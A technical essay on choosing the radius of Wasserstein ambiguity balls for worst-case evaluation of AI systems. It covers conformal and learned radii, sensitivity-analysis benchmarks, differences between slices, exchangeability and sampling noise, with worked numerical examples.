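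The radius shrinks as 1/√N for any fixed number of dimensions, because the method covers only the error that affects the decision. Blanchet and colleagues give the rate as 1/N because they measure the radius in squared distance. In squared distance, the concentration radius shrinks as N^(−2/m).

For a fixed system, the evaluator estimates the expected loss, and an ordinary confidence interval already covers the sampling error. For example, a failure rate of 7.2% on 10,000 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point, and calculating it requires no ground cost or ball. Sampling error alone is therefore a weak reason to report a worst-case score.

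### Learned and conformal radii

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, uses earlier problems to train two models. One predicts the distribution at the centre of the ball, and the other predicts the distance from that centre to the true distribution. Guo then corrects the predicted distance by conformal prediction. On a separate set of T calibration tasks, he subtracts the predicted distance from the actual distance and sorts the differences from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, he sets the radius for a new task by adding the difference ranked 0.95 × (T + 1), rounded up, to the predicted distance. This requires at least 19 calibration tasks.

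The corrected ball contains the true distribution with at least 95% probability if the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The probability is an average over tasks. Guo tested the method on a stock-ordering problem with 25,000 test tasks and on simulated portfolios with 4,000.

| Choice of radius | Stock ordering: balls containing the truth | Mean radius | Portfolios: balls containing the truth | Mean radius |
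|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, centred on the sample | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Learned | 95.6% | 10.0 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Learned, with conformal correction | 95.5% | 10.0 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 100% | 1.119 |

The conformal correction brought coverage close to the target in both problems, but it didn't consistently give smaller radii or better decisions. In stock ordering, the learned radius was already well calibrated, and the bootstrap led to cheaper decisions. For the portfolios, Guo found no detectable difference in decision quality between the conformal method and the bootstrap. An evaluator has less reason to care about decision quality, but the size of the radius still matters because a larger radius raises the reported score.

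The portfolio figures use an approximate distance, which differed from the exact one by 25% on average in a check of ten cases. The worst-case bounds held in every portfolio test for all four methods, even the bootstrap, whose balls apparently never contained the true distribution (the zero in the table). Average coverage also hides large differences in stock ordering, where conformal coverage ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% depending on the demand pattern and sample size.

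Another 2026 paper, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues), applies conformal prediction to individual scores within one sample. The goal is a threshold that a new score will stay below with, say, 90% probability. With 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, one of their conformal rules sets this threshold at roughly the 94th percentile of the sample instead of the 90th. The gap between these two percentiles is in the units of the score, like a radius, and Long and colleagues suggest it as a starting value for one. However, they warn that it is not generally a certified Wasserstein radius, because it protects only one percentile, while the ball has to contain the whole distribution.

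For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the conformal gap is about 0.039 and the certified radius, for the distance of order infinity, is 0.043. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the lowest probability density in the range, while the conformal gap depends on the density near the chosen percentile. If scores were ten times sparser in a part of the range away from that percentile, the certified radius would be 0.43 and the gap would still be about 0.039. The lowest density is usually unknown, so practitioners tune the radius and lose the guarantee.

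### Sampling error and shift

All of these radii measure uncertainty about the distribution behind the sample. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees for new data require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. They conclude that under such guarantees the method protects against overfitting but not against appreciable shifts.

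The chatbot's evaluation distribution lies 0.5 from the mix of prompts in use, where the failure rate is 13.6%. Suppose the failure rate for each number of typing errors is known, and the sample has the same share of prompts with each number of errors as the evaluation distribution. With 100 prompts, the 95% radius is 0.13 and the worst-case score is about 10%. With 10,000 prompts, the radius is 0.013 and the score is about 7.5%. Both scores understate the failure rate in use, and the larger test set understates it more because its radius is smaller. As the sample grows, it converges to the evaluation distribution, which is still 0.5 from the mix in use.

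Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a similar lower limit on the radius for predictive models. If a model has the wrong form, refitting it to more data brings it closer to the best model of that form, which is still some distance from the truth. Any ball that reliably contains the truth must have a radius of at least that distance. They learn a correction from separate calibration data, after which the required radius can shrink to zero. This works because the calibration data come from the population the decisions will apply to, but an evaluator often has no such data before release.

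Conformal radii have the same limitation when exchangeability fails. In another of Guo's experiments, a conformal radius around a learned centre covered the truth in 94.7% of tasks similar to the calibration tasks. Coverage fell to 76.2% in one range of unfamiliar conditions and to 19.4% when the predictive model was deliberately wrong. In a separate simulation of 1,500 time steps with an abrupt change, a fixed conformal rule covered the truth in 59.3% of steps and an adaptive rule in 94.9%. The adaptive rule needed data from the new conditions to widen the ball after the change.

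Long and colleagues therefore divide the radius into two parts, one for sampling error and one for shift. By the triangle inequality, if the sample lies within r of its source and the source lies within η of the deployment distribution, a ball of radius r + η around the sample contains the deployment distribution. More test data reduces r but not η. Long and colleagues suggest setting η from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or varying it to see how the results change.

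No method can choose η well without any information about the shift. Li, Mao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. Their bound includes the distance from the ball to the deployment distribution, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant. This term falls to zero once the radius reaches the size of the shift, but a larger radius adds a penalty for caution. They find that distributionally robust optimisation is the better of two robust methods when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. The distances between existing slices can be used to estimate that size, although they also include sampling noise.

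## Setting the radius from differences between slices

Data from several sites, years or languages show how much populations have differed so far. An evaluator who uses slice benchmarking assumes that the deployment distribution will differ by a similar amount, or by some multiple of it. For example, if failure rates in existing languages differ by up to three percentage points, a team might plan for a new language whose failure rate differs by three points, or by six to be cautious. Economists and statisticians developed this kind of reasoning to judge the effect of unmeasured variables.

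### Judging an unmeasured influence by measured ones

Suppose a study finds that people who took a training course earn £1,000 a year more than people of the same age and education who didn't. Motivated people may be more likely to enrol and to earn more, but nobody measured motivation. Motivation would then be a confounder, a variable that affects both who gets a treatment and the outcome. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change their conclusion. According to *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026), the main difficulty is deciding which strengths are plausible.

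Researchers can compare the unmeasured variable with a measured one. For example, leaving out education might raise the estimated benefit by £300, from £1,000 to £1,300. If motivation, which they didn't measure, matters as much as education, the true benefit is about £700. Motivation would have to matter more than three times as much as education to account for the whole £1,000.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) cites Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) and Oster (2019) for earlier comparisons with an observed baseline, and credits Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) with formal bounds for linear regression. Cinelli and Hazlett describe a confounder by the share it explains of the variation in treatment that the measured variables leave unexplained, and the share it explains of the remaining variation in the outcome. Their bounds turn a judgement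 such as "no stronger than education" into limits on these shares, and therefore on the bias.

*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) also reports a problem with the simpler method of leaving out a measured variable and recalculating. A researcher who uses it can be right about how the unmeasured confounder compares with the measured one and still underestimate the bias.

*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) addresses a problem closer to evaluation under shift, which is how to apply an experiment's results to another population. Researchers reweight the participants to resemble that population, and can then leave out one characteristic, re-estimate the weights and see how much they change. The paper compares an omitted variable with a measured one using two multipliers, one for how unbalanced the variable is between the populations and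 one for how closely that imbalance is related to the treatment effect. When both equal 1, the omitted variable is as strong as the measured one. Both factors matter for slices too, since two languages can differ greatly in vocabulary without differing in how often a system fails.

The closest parallel to slices by year is in studies that follow groups before and after a policy change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* notes that researchers may be willing to assume that confounding after the change is no stronger than that revealed by earlier periods. An evaluator makes a similar assumption by expecting next year's prompts to differ from this year's no more than past years' prompts differed from each other.

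These comparisons can't rule out a stronger unmeasured influence, as both *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) and *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warn. The second paper describes benchmarking as most useful when researchers already have good reasons to think certain kinds of variables matter. For an AI evaluator, this means choosing slices whose differences resemble the expected change. Differences between countries are little help in predicting what will happen when a new feature lets users upload documents.

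### The Kenyan calibration

Adjaho and Christensen set the radius of a Wasserstein ball from a measured difference. Their data come from an experiment by McKenzie and Puerto (2021), who offered business training to rural Kenyan firms led by women and measured profits over the following four years. A policymaker who uses the results to decide on a training programme therefore relies on an experiment at least four years old, and profits may have changed since.

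Firms that received no training show roughly how large this change could be. Their average profits were about 1,467 Kenyan shillings one year after the training and 1,493 three years after it, a rise of 13 shillings a year. At that rate, profits would rise by 52 shillings over four years, and Adjaho and Christensen suggest that an ε of about 50 could be reasonable. Within their ball, the average treatment effect can change by at most ε. The training raised profits by 157 shillings after one year, so a radius of 50 allows the effect to fall by slightly less than a third, to about 107.

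The calculation extrapolates two years of change to four by assuming a steady trend. If each year's change in profits were instead independent of the others, the typical change would grow with the square root of time, so 26 shillings over two years would suggest about 37 over four.

A more serious problem is that a change in an average gives only a lower limit on the Wasserstein distance, because many firms could gain and many others lose while the average barely moves. The ground cost also counts changes in treated profits. If untreated profits rose by 13 shillings a year and treated profits fell by 13, the effect of training would shrink by 26 a year, twice as fast as the calibration allows. If both rose by 13, the distance would still be at least 26 a year, but the effect wouldn't change. Using untreated firms alone is therefore safe only if treated profits don't drift much in the opposite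 direction.

Sometimes a policymaker can measure the gap directly. Adjaho and Christensen, crediting Gechter (2024), note that the average untreated outcome in the target population is often known, even if nobody there has received the treatment. They suggest setting ε to the gap between this average and the average untreated outcome in the experiment, or using the limits on the target's treatment effect that Gechter derives from untreated outcomes.

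An AI developer replacing an older system could set the radius in a similar way. Suppose the old system fails on 9% of test prompts and 14% of prompts in use. The five-point gap is then a possible radius for the new system, provided that its failure rate rises by about as much between test prompts and prompts in use. This extends Gechter's idea to AI evaluation and is not a published rule.

The same reasoning applies to clinical trials that borrow patients from an earlier trial. Kimura and Tamano use the radius to limit how far the earlier patients may differ from the current ones, and they treat it as a sensitivity parameter for regulators to examine. Since both trials have control groups, one possible benchmark for the radius is the gap between the control groups' outcomes times a multiplier c chosen by the analyst. For example, if 30% of current controls and 24% of earlier controls responded,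 the gap would be six points, and c = 1.5 would give a radius of nine points. If the earlier controls received 40% of the weight in a combined average, they could bias it by at most 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points. Kimura and Tamano's test subtracts this worst-case bias from the estimated benefit.

### Radii from distances between sites

*Where to Experiment?* (Bouyamourn, 2025), the first version of Bouyamourn's site-selection paper, gives an explicit rule for setting the radius from observed differences. He argues that nobody can know how much shift to guard against without making assumptions. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which people can't assign probabilities. His rule therefore offers researchers several radii, scaled to the variation in their own data.

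The researcher first computes the distance between every pair of candidate sites, using characteristics such as income or population. An algorithm picks the best set of sites for a radius of zero, then repeats the choice at larger radii, taken from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the pairwise distances. This search ends when the chosen set stops changing or its overlap with the original set falls below 50%. Overlap here is the number of sites in both sets divided by the number in either. A finer search then finds three radii:

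| Level of robustness | Overlap with the sites chosen at radius zero |
|---|---|
| Moderate | 75–90% |
| High | 50–75% |
| Maximum | below 50% |

For each level, the rule takes the smallest radius that gives an overlap in the stated range. With few sites, some levels may not exist. If the researcher selects five sites and a larger radius replaces one of them, the two sets share four of six distinct sites, an overlap of 67%, so a moderate level is impossible. A moderate level requires at least seven sites.

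This method chooses the sites again as the radius grows, so it can't be applied directly to a fixed AI system, where the evaluator has no sites to choose. The evaluator can still set the radius to a percentile of the distances between slices. In simulations based on a microcredit experiment in Morocco, Bouyamourn sets it to the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the distances between sites. He represents each site by its average characteristics. Slices of prompts also differ in their spread, so an evaluator needs the distance between whole distributions, which is at least as large as the distance between their averages.

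In these simulations, Bouyamourn moved the sites' characteristics away from their average, in units of half the median distance between sites. Among 20 candidate sites, robust selection gave the most accurate average effect at shifts of 1.7 and 3.4 units, while other methods did better at 0.9 units or less. He suggests as a heuristic that robust methods are preferable when the shift exceeds 1.7 times the observed variation, but evaluators elsewhere cannot adopt 1.7 as a multiplier. With 20 sites, he tested no shift between 0.9 and 1.7, so the crossover could lie anywhere between them. With 25 candidate sites and characteristics that predicted effects poorly, robust selection was already ahead by 3.5% at 0.5 units.

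### A procedure for AI evaluation

Combining these methods gives a procedure for evaluating an AI system. The individual methods are published, but the combination is derived from them and is not an established method.

1. Fix the slices before looking at the system's scores, and choose an attribute that resembles the expected shift. Use languages if the system will be released in new languages, or years if the main concern is change over time.
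2. Fix the ground cost and the order of the Wasserstein distance, and use the same ones for measuring the slices and building the ball.
3. Compute the distances between slices. The evaluator can compare each slice with the pool of all slices, each slice with the pool of the others (leave-one-out), or every pair of slices.
4. Summarize the distances in one number, such as their maximum, their average or a quantile.
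5. Multiply this number by a factor k. Setting k = 1 means planning for a shift as large as the summary, and k = 2 means planning for one twice as large.
6. Plot the worst-case score for every radius from zero to well beyond the result, and mark the benchmark on the curve.

The kind of comparison in step 3 should match the shift in question. A leave-one-out distance measures how much one group differs from the others combined, which resembles what an evaluator faces when a new group appears. A pairwise distance suits a ball centred on a single slice, for instance when a developer tests a system in one hospital and sells it to another. If the ball is centred on the pool, the largest pairwise distance is a more cautious choice, because the distance from a slice to the pool can't exceed it.

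Plotting the whole curve makes the result less dependent on the choices in steps 3 to 5. Adjaho and Christensen suggest similar plots for comparing how well policies hold up as the set of possible target populations grows. The curve also gives the break-even radius, the smallest radius at which the worst-case score crosses a stated limit. Dividing this radius by the benchmark shows how many times larger than the observed differences a shift would have to be before the system could fail the test. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) similarly compares the strength of confounding that would overturn a result with the strength of measured confounders.

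### Five slices

In an invented test with five slices of equal size, a system fails at rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8%, which gives a pooled failure rate of 4%. For now, the distance between slices depends only on outcomes, not prompts. The ground cost is 1 for changing a pass into a failure or the reverse, so the distance between two slices is the difference between their failure rates.

| Failure rate of the slice | Distance to the pool | Average of the other four | Leave-one-out distance |
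|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 4.5% | 2.5 points |
| 3% | 1 point | 4.25% | 1.25 points |
| 3% | 1 point | 4.25% | 1.25 points |
| 4% | 0 points | 4% | 0 points |
| 8% | 4 points | 3% | 5 points |

The largest pairwise distance is six points, between the slices at 2% and 8%. With this ground cost, the worst-case failure rate is the pooled rate plus the radius, up to 100%, as in Kimura and Tamano's result for pass-or-fail outcomes. Different summaries therefore give these scores:

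| Summary of the distances | Radius | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Median pairwise | 1.5 points | 5.5% |
| Average leave-one-out | 2 points | 6% |
| Largest slice-to-pool | 4 points | 8% |
| 75th percentile of pairwise | 4.75 points | 8.75% |
| Largest leave-one-out | 5 points | 9% |
| Largest pairwise | 6 points | 10% |

Using the largest slice-to-pool distance as the radius gives back the worst slice's failure rate, because it adds the gap between the pooled rate and the worst slice's rate to the pooled rate. An evaluator could read this number from the slice scores without any ball. The leave-one-out distance is larger because it excludes the slice being compared from the pool, and including that slice pulls the pool towards it. With n slices of equal size, excluding the slice multiplies the distance by n/(n − 1), here 5/4.

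Medians and averages describe a typical difference between slices, which may be useful for planning, but they can be misleading when reported as worst cases. At the median pairwise distance, the score is 5.5%, well below the 8% that the system has already reached on one slice, so the score doesn't cover even the known groups.

The evaluator can also leave out several slices at once. The survival-analysis paper does this with confounders, averaging the result over every set of d variables. For the five slices, the largest leave-two-out distance is 3.3 points, found by comparing the average of the 4% and 8% slices with the average of the other three. This is smaller than the largest leave-one-out distance because an extreme slice counts for less in a group of two. Leaving out one slice therefore suits a release to a single new group, while leaving out several suits a release to a mixture of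 new groups.

If a regulator tolerates a worst-case failure rate of 10%, the break-even radius is six points. That is 1.5 times the largest slice-to-pool distance, 1.2 times the largest leave-one-out distance and equal to the largest pairwise distance. The system has some margin under the first two comparisons and none under the third, so a report that gives the radius as a multiple, such as 1.5, has to include which distance was multiplied.

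How the evaluator draws the slices matters just as much. Merging the slices at 2% and 8% gives one slice with a failure rate of 5%. The pooled rate is still 4%, but the largest pairwise distance falls from six percentage points to two, so the worst-case score falls from 10% to 6%. A developer who defines the slices after seeing the scores could make the system's performance look more even than it is.

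Small slices create the opposite problem, because noise inflates the observed distances between them. Suppose the true failure rate is 4% on every slice and each slice has 100 prompts. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 4.5 points between the highest and lowest observed rates. With 2,000 prompts per slice, the average gap would be about one point. To see how much of the observed distance could be noise, an evaluator can shuffle the prompts among the slices many times and recompute the largest distance each time.

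A distance also doesn't distinguish between better and worse. Suppose the system fails at a rate of 8% on four of five equally sized slices and 2% on the fifth. The pooled rate is 6.8%, the fifth slice is 4.8 points away, and using that distance as the radius gives a worst-case score of 11.6%. No slice has a failure rate above 8%, and the unusually good result on the fifth slice has raised the worst-case score. This is reasonable only if a difference in the good direction is evidence that an equally large one could occur in the bad direction.

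### Choosing a centre for several sources

So far the ball has been centred on the pool. In *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead centre it on a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average distribution chosen to lie close to all the sources. They credit this idea to Lau and Liu and apply it to problems such as combining brain scans from several hospitals. Their learned version of the method sets the radius during training, along with other parameters.

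A simpler rule would set the radius from the sources' distances to the barycenter, such as the largest of them. In the five-slice example, the barycenter, which is the distribution with the smallest total distance to the slices, has a failure rate of 3%. The furthest slice is five points away, so the worst-case score is 3 + 5 = 8%. The smallest ball that contains all five slices has its centre at 5% and a radius of three points, which also gives 8%. A ball just large enough to contain every slice gives the worst slice's failure rate whenever that slice is the furthest from the centre, wherever the centre lies.

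In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) draw a separate ball around each source and keep only the distributions that lie in all of them. Each radius reflects how far that source may be from the target. A small hospital might set a small radius for its own few records and a larger one for the many records of a distant medical centre. Every source can exclude distributions, so the result is less cautious than a single ball enclosing everything.

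With a radius of six points around each of the five slices, the slice at 2% limits the failure rate to 8%, and the other slices allow higher rates. The worst-case score is therefore 8%, which is again the worst slice's rate. A ball of the same radius around the pool gives 10%. If the radii are smaller than three points, the balls around the slices at 2% and 8% don't overlap, so no distribution satisfies every constraint.

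The evaluator still has to choose the radii when combining the sources in this way. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) adds a second dataset from another period, region or source. The method requires a known or estimated distance between that dataset's distribution and the true one, and in the main approach the radii are chosen by cross-validation. An evaluator with no data from deployment can't choose radii this way for the deployment distribution and has to use differences between the sources instead.

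### Distances in outcomes and distances in inputs

When the ground cost uses only outcomes, the worst-case score depends only on the slices' failure rates. The score is then easy to calculate, but it can rank a better system below a worse one. A system that fails on 8% of the prompts in every slice has a radius of zero and a worst-case score of 8%. The system in the five-slice example does at least as well on every slice and has half the average failure rate, but its score is 10% if the radius is the largest pairwise distance.

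Distances between inputs avoid this problem because they don't depend on the system. An evaluator can use the same radius for every system, so a system that does at least as well as another on every possible prompt never receives a worse score. The evaluator can also calculate the radius before testing begins, without grading any answers, so developers can't adjust it to suit their results.

The chatbot in the earlier example fails on 2%, 10% and 30% of prompts with zero, one and two typing errors. Suppose its test prompts come in equal numbers from email, a website and a phone app.

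| Slice | No errors | One error | Two errors | Failure rate | Distance to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 75% | 20% | 5% | 5.0% | 0.20 |
| Website | 65% | 28% | 7% | 6.2% | 0.08 |
| Phone app | 40% | 42% | 18% | 10.4% | 0.28 |
| Pool | 60% | 30% | 10% | 7.2% | 0 |

Turning the pool into the phone slice means moving 20% of the prompts across the gap between zero and one error and 8% across the gap between one and two, for a distance of 0.28. The largest leave-one-out distance is 0.42 and the largest pairwise distance is 0.48. Assuming, as before, that no prompt has more than two errors, these radii give the following scores:

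| Summary | Radius from inputs | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest slice-to-pool | 0.28 | 12.8% |
| Largest leave-one-out | 0.42 | 14.9% |
| Largest pairwise | 0.48 | 15.7% |

With the slice-to-pool radius, the worst-case failure rate no longer equals the worst slice's 10.4%, as it did in the outcome-based version. The phone slice is only one of many distributions at a distance of 0.28 from the pool. Its users make more errors of both kinds, which adds 3.2 points to the pooled failure rate. An adversary limited to the same distance only turns one-error prompts into two-error prompts, where each added error raises the failure rate most, and this adds 5.6 points.

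This extra caution can be excessive, because prompts can differ in many ways that don't affect a system's failures, and a ground cost that counts those differences inflates the radius. A ground cost can also miss differences that do affect failures. If phone users asked harder questions as well as making more typing errors, the phone slice could have a much higher failure rate at the same distance of 0.28. Comparing both kinds of distance can reveal such cases, since finding slices that are close in inputs but far apart in outcomes suggests that the ground cost has left something out.

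For the regulator who tolerates worst-case scores up to 15%, the chatbot's break-even radius is about 0.43. The chatbot passes with the slice-to-pool and leave-one-out radii and fails with the pairwise radius. The mix of prompts in use lies 0.5 from the pool, which is outside all three balls. The chatbot's failure rate on that mix is 13.6%, which is still below the leave-one-out and pairwise scores but above the slice-to-pool score of 12.8%.

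## When differences between slices predict the next shift

Setting the radius from slices amounts to a forecast about the next population, and the forecast depends on four premises:

- The deployment distribution is exchangeable with the slices, so nothing marks it out in advance as closer or further away.
- The measured distances reflect real differences between slices and not the luck of small samples.
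- The slices are about as broad as the population in which the system will operate.
- The system has the same chance of failing on a given prompt in a test and in use.

### The chance of a larger distance

Suppose the evaluator measures how far each of K slices lies from a fixed reference, such as last year's test set, and uses the largest distance as the radius of a ball around that reference. Call the slice distances D₁ to D_K, and let D_{K+1} be the unknown distance of the deployment distribution. If the K + 1 distributions are exchangeable, their distances are too, and each distance is equally likely to be the largest. Therefore

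$$\Pr\{D_{K+1}>\max(D_1,\dots,D_K)\}\le\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

Ties can only lower this probability. By the same reasoning, the deployment distance exceeds the second-largest slice distance with probability at most 2/(K + 1).

| Number of slices | Chance of exceeding the largest distance | Chance of exceeding the second-largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

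With exact distances and an exact worst-case score, the chance that the score is too low is no higher than the figures in the table.

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument, but usually for single observations. Extending it to slices is a derivation, not a published guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on the error rate of models that may decline to answer, treating individual questions as exchangeable. A test with 1,000 questions in five languages has 1,000 exchangeable items under that assumption but only five under the slice argument, so adding questions in the same languages doesn't change the 17%.

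The 17% is an average over all the sets of slices the evaluator might have collected. A particular set can be unusually uniform and give a radius that is much too small. If the distances are independent and have no ties, the chance of a miss for a particular set is greater than x with probability (1 − x)^K. For five slices, 0.7⁵ is 0.17, so about one evaluator in six has a set with a chance of a miss above 30%. With 19 slices, about one in seven has a set with a chance of a miss above 10%.

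Ranks also don't show how large a miss is. If the deployment distribution is further away than the furthest slice, it may be only slightly further or ten times as far. Doubling the largest distance will reduce the chance of a miss, but exchangeability alone doesn't determine by how much.

The reference has to be fixed because a pool of the slices is typically closer to those slices than to a new one. Suppose the average number of typing errors varies independently from slice to slice with standard deviation σ. With five equally sized slices, a slice's average typically differs from the pool's by 0.89σ, while a new slice's differs by 1.10σ, which is 22% more. Leave-one-out distances nearly remove this gap, since each slice typically differs from the pool of the other four by 1.12σ. However, the exact limit of 1/(K + 1) is not guaranteed for leave-one-out distances, because each has a different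 reference.

### When deployment is not one more slice

Exchangeability fails most plainly when the data have a trend. If prompts move steadily away from those of a reference year, each year lies further from the reference than all earlier years. Next year's distance is then certain to exceed the largest so far, whereas under exchangeability the probability would be 1/(K + 1). An evaluator can check for a trend by listing the distances by year. Five exchangeable distances without ties have 120 equally likely orders, so a rise every year would have a 1 in 120 chance. If there is a trend, the year-to-year changes may still be exchangeable, and the evaluator can use the largest one as the radius of a ball around the latest year.

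Companies don't choose new markets at random either. A developer may start with the languages for which it has the most data and add the others later, so each new language is likely to be harder than the existing ones. The problem is worse if the data depend on failures, for example when a vendor has records only from customers who kept using the product. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reports the effect of this kind of selection in simulated consumer surveys. When people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of simulations.

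Developers may also have tuned a system on the available slices. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a contest among 149 teams building AI agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, the correlation between ranks on the public and hidden evaluations was 0.69 among 20 teams, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden one. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, which is too few to conclude much (the 95% interval is about −0.64 to 0.45). Tuning to the public tasks could explain the lower scores. If so, differences among public slices would do little to predict the change from public to hidden tasks.

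Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents on all but one subset of a benchmark, checking the ranking on the subset left out, and repeating this for every subset. They have not yet run the experiment, which would test whether rankings transfer. The analogous test of a radius always gives one miss in K slices if the radius is set to the largest distance from a fixed reference to any of the remaining slices. The furthest slice falls outside the ball when it is held out, and all the others fall inside. The evaluator learns only the size of the miss, which is the ratio of the largest distance to the second-largest. Using earlier slices to predict later ones is a better test because the number of misses can vary.

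### Sampling noise in the distances

Two random halves of one slice differ by chance, even though they come from the same distribution. The distance between them is a noise floor, and a distance of about that size between two slices is no evidence that they come from different distributions. For the chatbot, two random samples of 100 prompts from the evaluation distribution are about 0.09 errors per prompt apart on average. With 10,000 prompts in each sample, the average distance is about 0.009.

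A fair comparison needs samples of the same size, because halves are noisier than whole slices. One way to do this is to compare half of the email slice with half of the phone-app slice, and then with the other half of the email slice. Repeating this with many random splits gives an average distance between slices and an average noise floor.

Subtracting the floor from the measured distance works when the true distance is zero, but it removes too much when the true distance is large. The email and phone-app slices are 0.48 apart, and samples of 100 prompts from each give an average distance very close to 0.48, since random errors in both directions mostly cancel out. Subtracting the 0.09 floor would give a radius of 0.39 and lower the worst-case score from 15.7% to 14.5%, so the chatbot would pass a 15% limit only because of the correction.

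Subtracting squares works better in this example. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, derive a result for the difference between two samples in the average of one feature, measured in standard deviations. In their model of random shifts, the expected square of this difference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n_P}+\frac{1}{n_Q}+\delta^2,$$

where n_P and n_Q are the sample sizes and δ is the strength of the real shift. Two slices of 100 prompts have a noise term of 0.02, so their averages typically differ by 0.14 standard deviations even without any shift. If the average squared difference over many features is 0.06, the part due to real shift is 0.04, and δ is 0.2.

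Their formula is for averages, not Wasserstein distances, but the same subtraction can serve as a rough correction. The result is zero when the measured distance equals the floor, while a measured distance of 0.48 falls only to 0.47. The floor is much higher when each prompt is represented by many numbers.

### What a ball that reaches every slice contains

Often the next population is a new mixture of familiar groups. A ball large enough to contain every slice contains all such mixtures, whether or not the deployment distribution is exchangeable with the slices. To see why, take slices P₁ to P_K, a reference R and weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1. For each slice, take the cheapest transport plan from the slice to R, and combine the plans using the same weights. The combined plan turns the mixture into R, and its cost is the weighted average of the separate costs. A cheaper plan may exist,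 so

$$W\Big(\sum_k w_kP_k,\;R\Big)\le\sum_k w_k\,W(P_k,R)\le\max_k W(P_k,R).$$

This property, called convexity, matters because a change in the mix alone can break a guarantee. Salem and colleagues let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer science questions only when its confidence was above a threshold. They set the threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, to keep the error rate among the answered questions at or below 10%. They then changed the mix to 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% in their test without a shift. When they used a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the error rate never exceeded 10%.

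If moving a question by one level of difficulty counts as a distance of 1, the new mix is 0.33 from the equal mix, and the hard slice is 1.0 from it. A ball centered on the equal mix that reached the hard slice would easily have contained the new mix.

Bouyamourn gives an example in which reweighting reverses a conclusion. An experiment in rural Morocco had found that access to microcredit raised annual profits from self-employment by 2,006 dirhams. He kept the same pairs of villages but gave more weight to those with low market potential, such as villages with few businesses and assets. A moderate reweighting turned the average gain into a loss of 723 dirhams, and a stronger one into a loss of 2,252.

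The ball also contains distributions that no mixture of slices could produce. For the pool of chatbot prompts, the largest distance between a slice and the pool is 0.28. In the worst distribution at that radius, 60% of prompts have no errors, 2% have one and 38% have two. In each of the three slices, between 20% and 42% of prompts have exactly one error, so any mixture of them must also fall in that range. It is hard to imagine a population in which people make either no errors or two, but almost never one.

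The ball includes such distributions because the radius limits how far probability moves but not in which direction, and it doesn't preserve the usual relationships between features. With a richer ground cost, the adversary could combine a child's vocabulary with a lawyer's question if the total change were small enough. An evaluator who cares only about new mixtures of the slices can avoid these cases by reporting the worst slice's failure rate, since no mixture can have a higher one.

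### How finely to slice

Convexity also explains why finer slices tend to lie further apart. A slice is a mixture of its parts, so at least one part must lie as far from the reference as the whole slice does. Splitting slices can therefore increase the largest distance but never reduce it.

Suppose the evaluator splits the chatbot's phone-app slice into two equal groups, new customers and returning customers.

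| Group | No errors | One error | Two errors | Distance to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app, all customers | 40% | 42% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Returning customers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| New customers | 20% | 54% | 26% | 0.56 |

The data and the system haven't changed, but the largest distance has doubled, and the worst-case score rises from 12.8% to 16.8%. If the evaluator keeps splitting until every slice holds a single prompt, the prompts with two errors are at a distance of 1.5 from the pool. A ball of that radius contains a population in which every prompt has two errors, so the worst-case score reaches 30%, the highest failure rate in the example.

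The right level of detail depends on the decision, so no calculation can identify it. A developer about to release a system in one more hospital should compare hospitals. Comparing wards would usually exaggerate the likely shift, and comparing countries would average out differences between hospitals in the same country. Likewise, dividing five hospitals into wards to obtain 19 slices doesn't reduce the chance of a miss for a sixth hospital to 5%, because a hospital is not exchangeable with wards, and wards in the same hospital tend to resemble each other.

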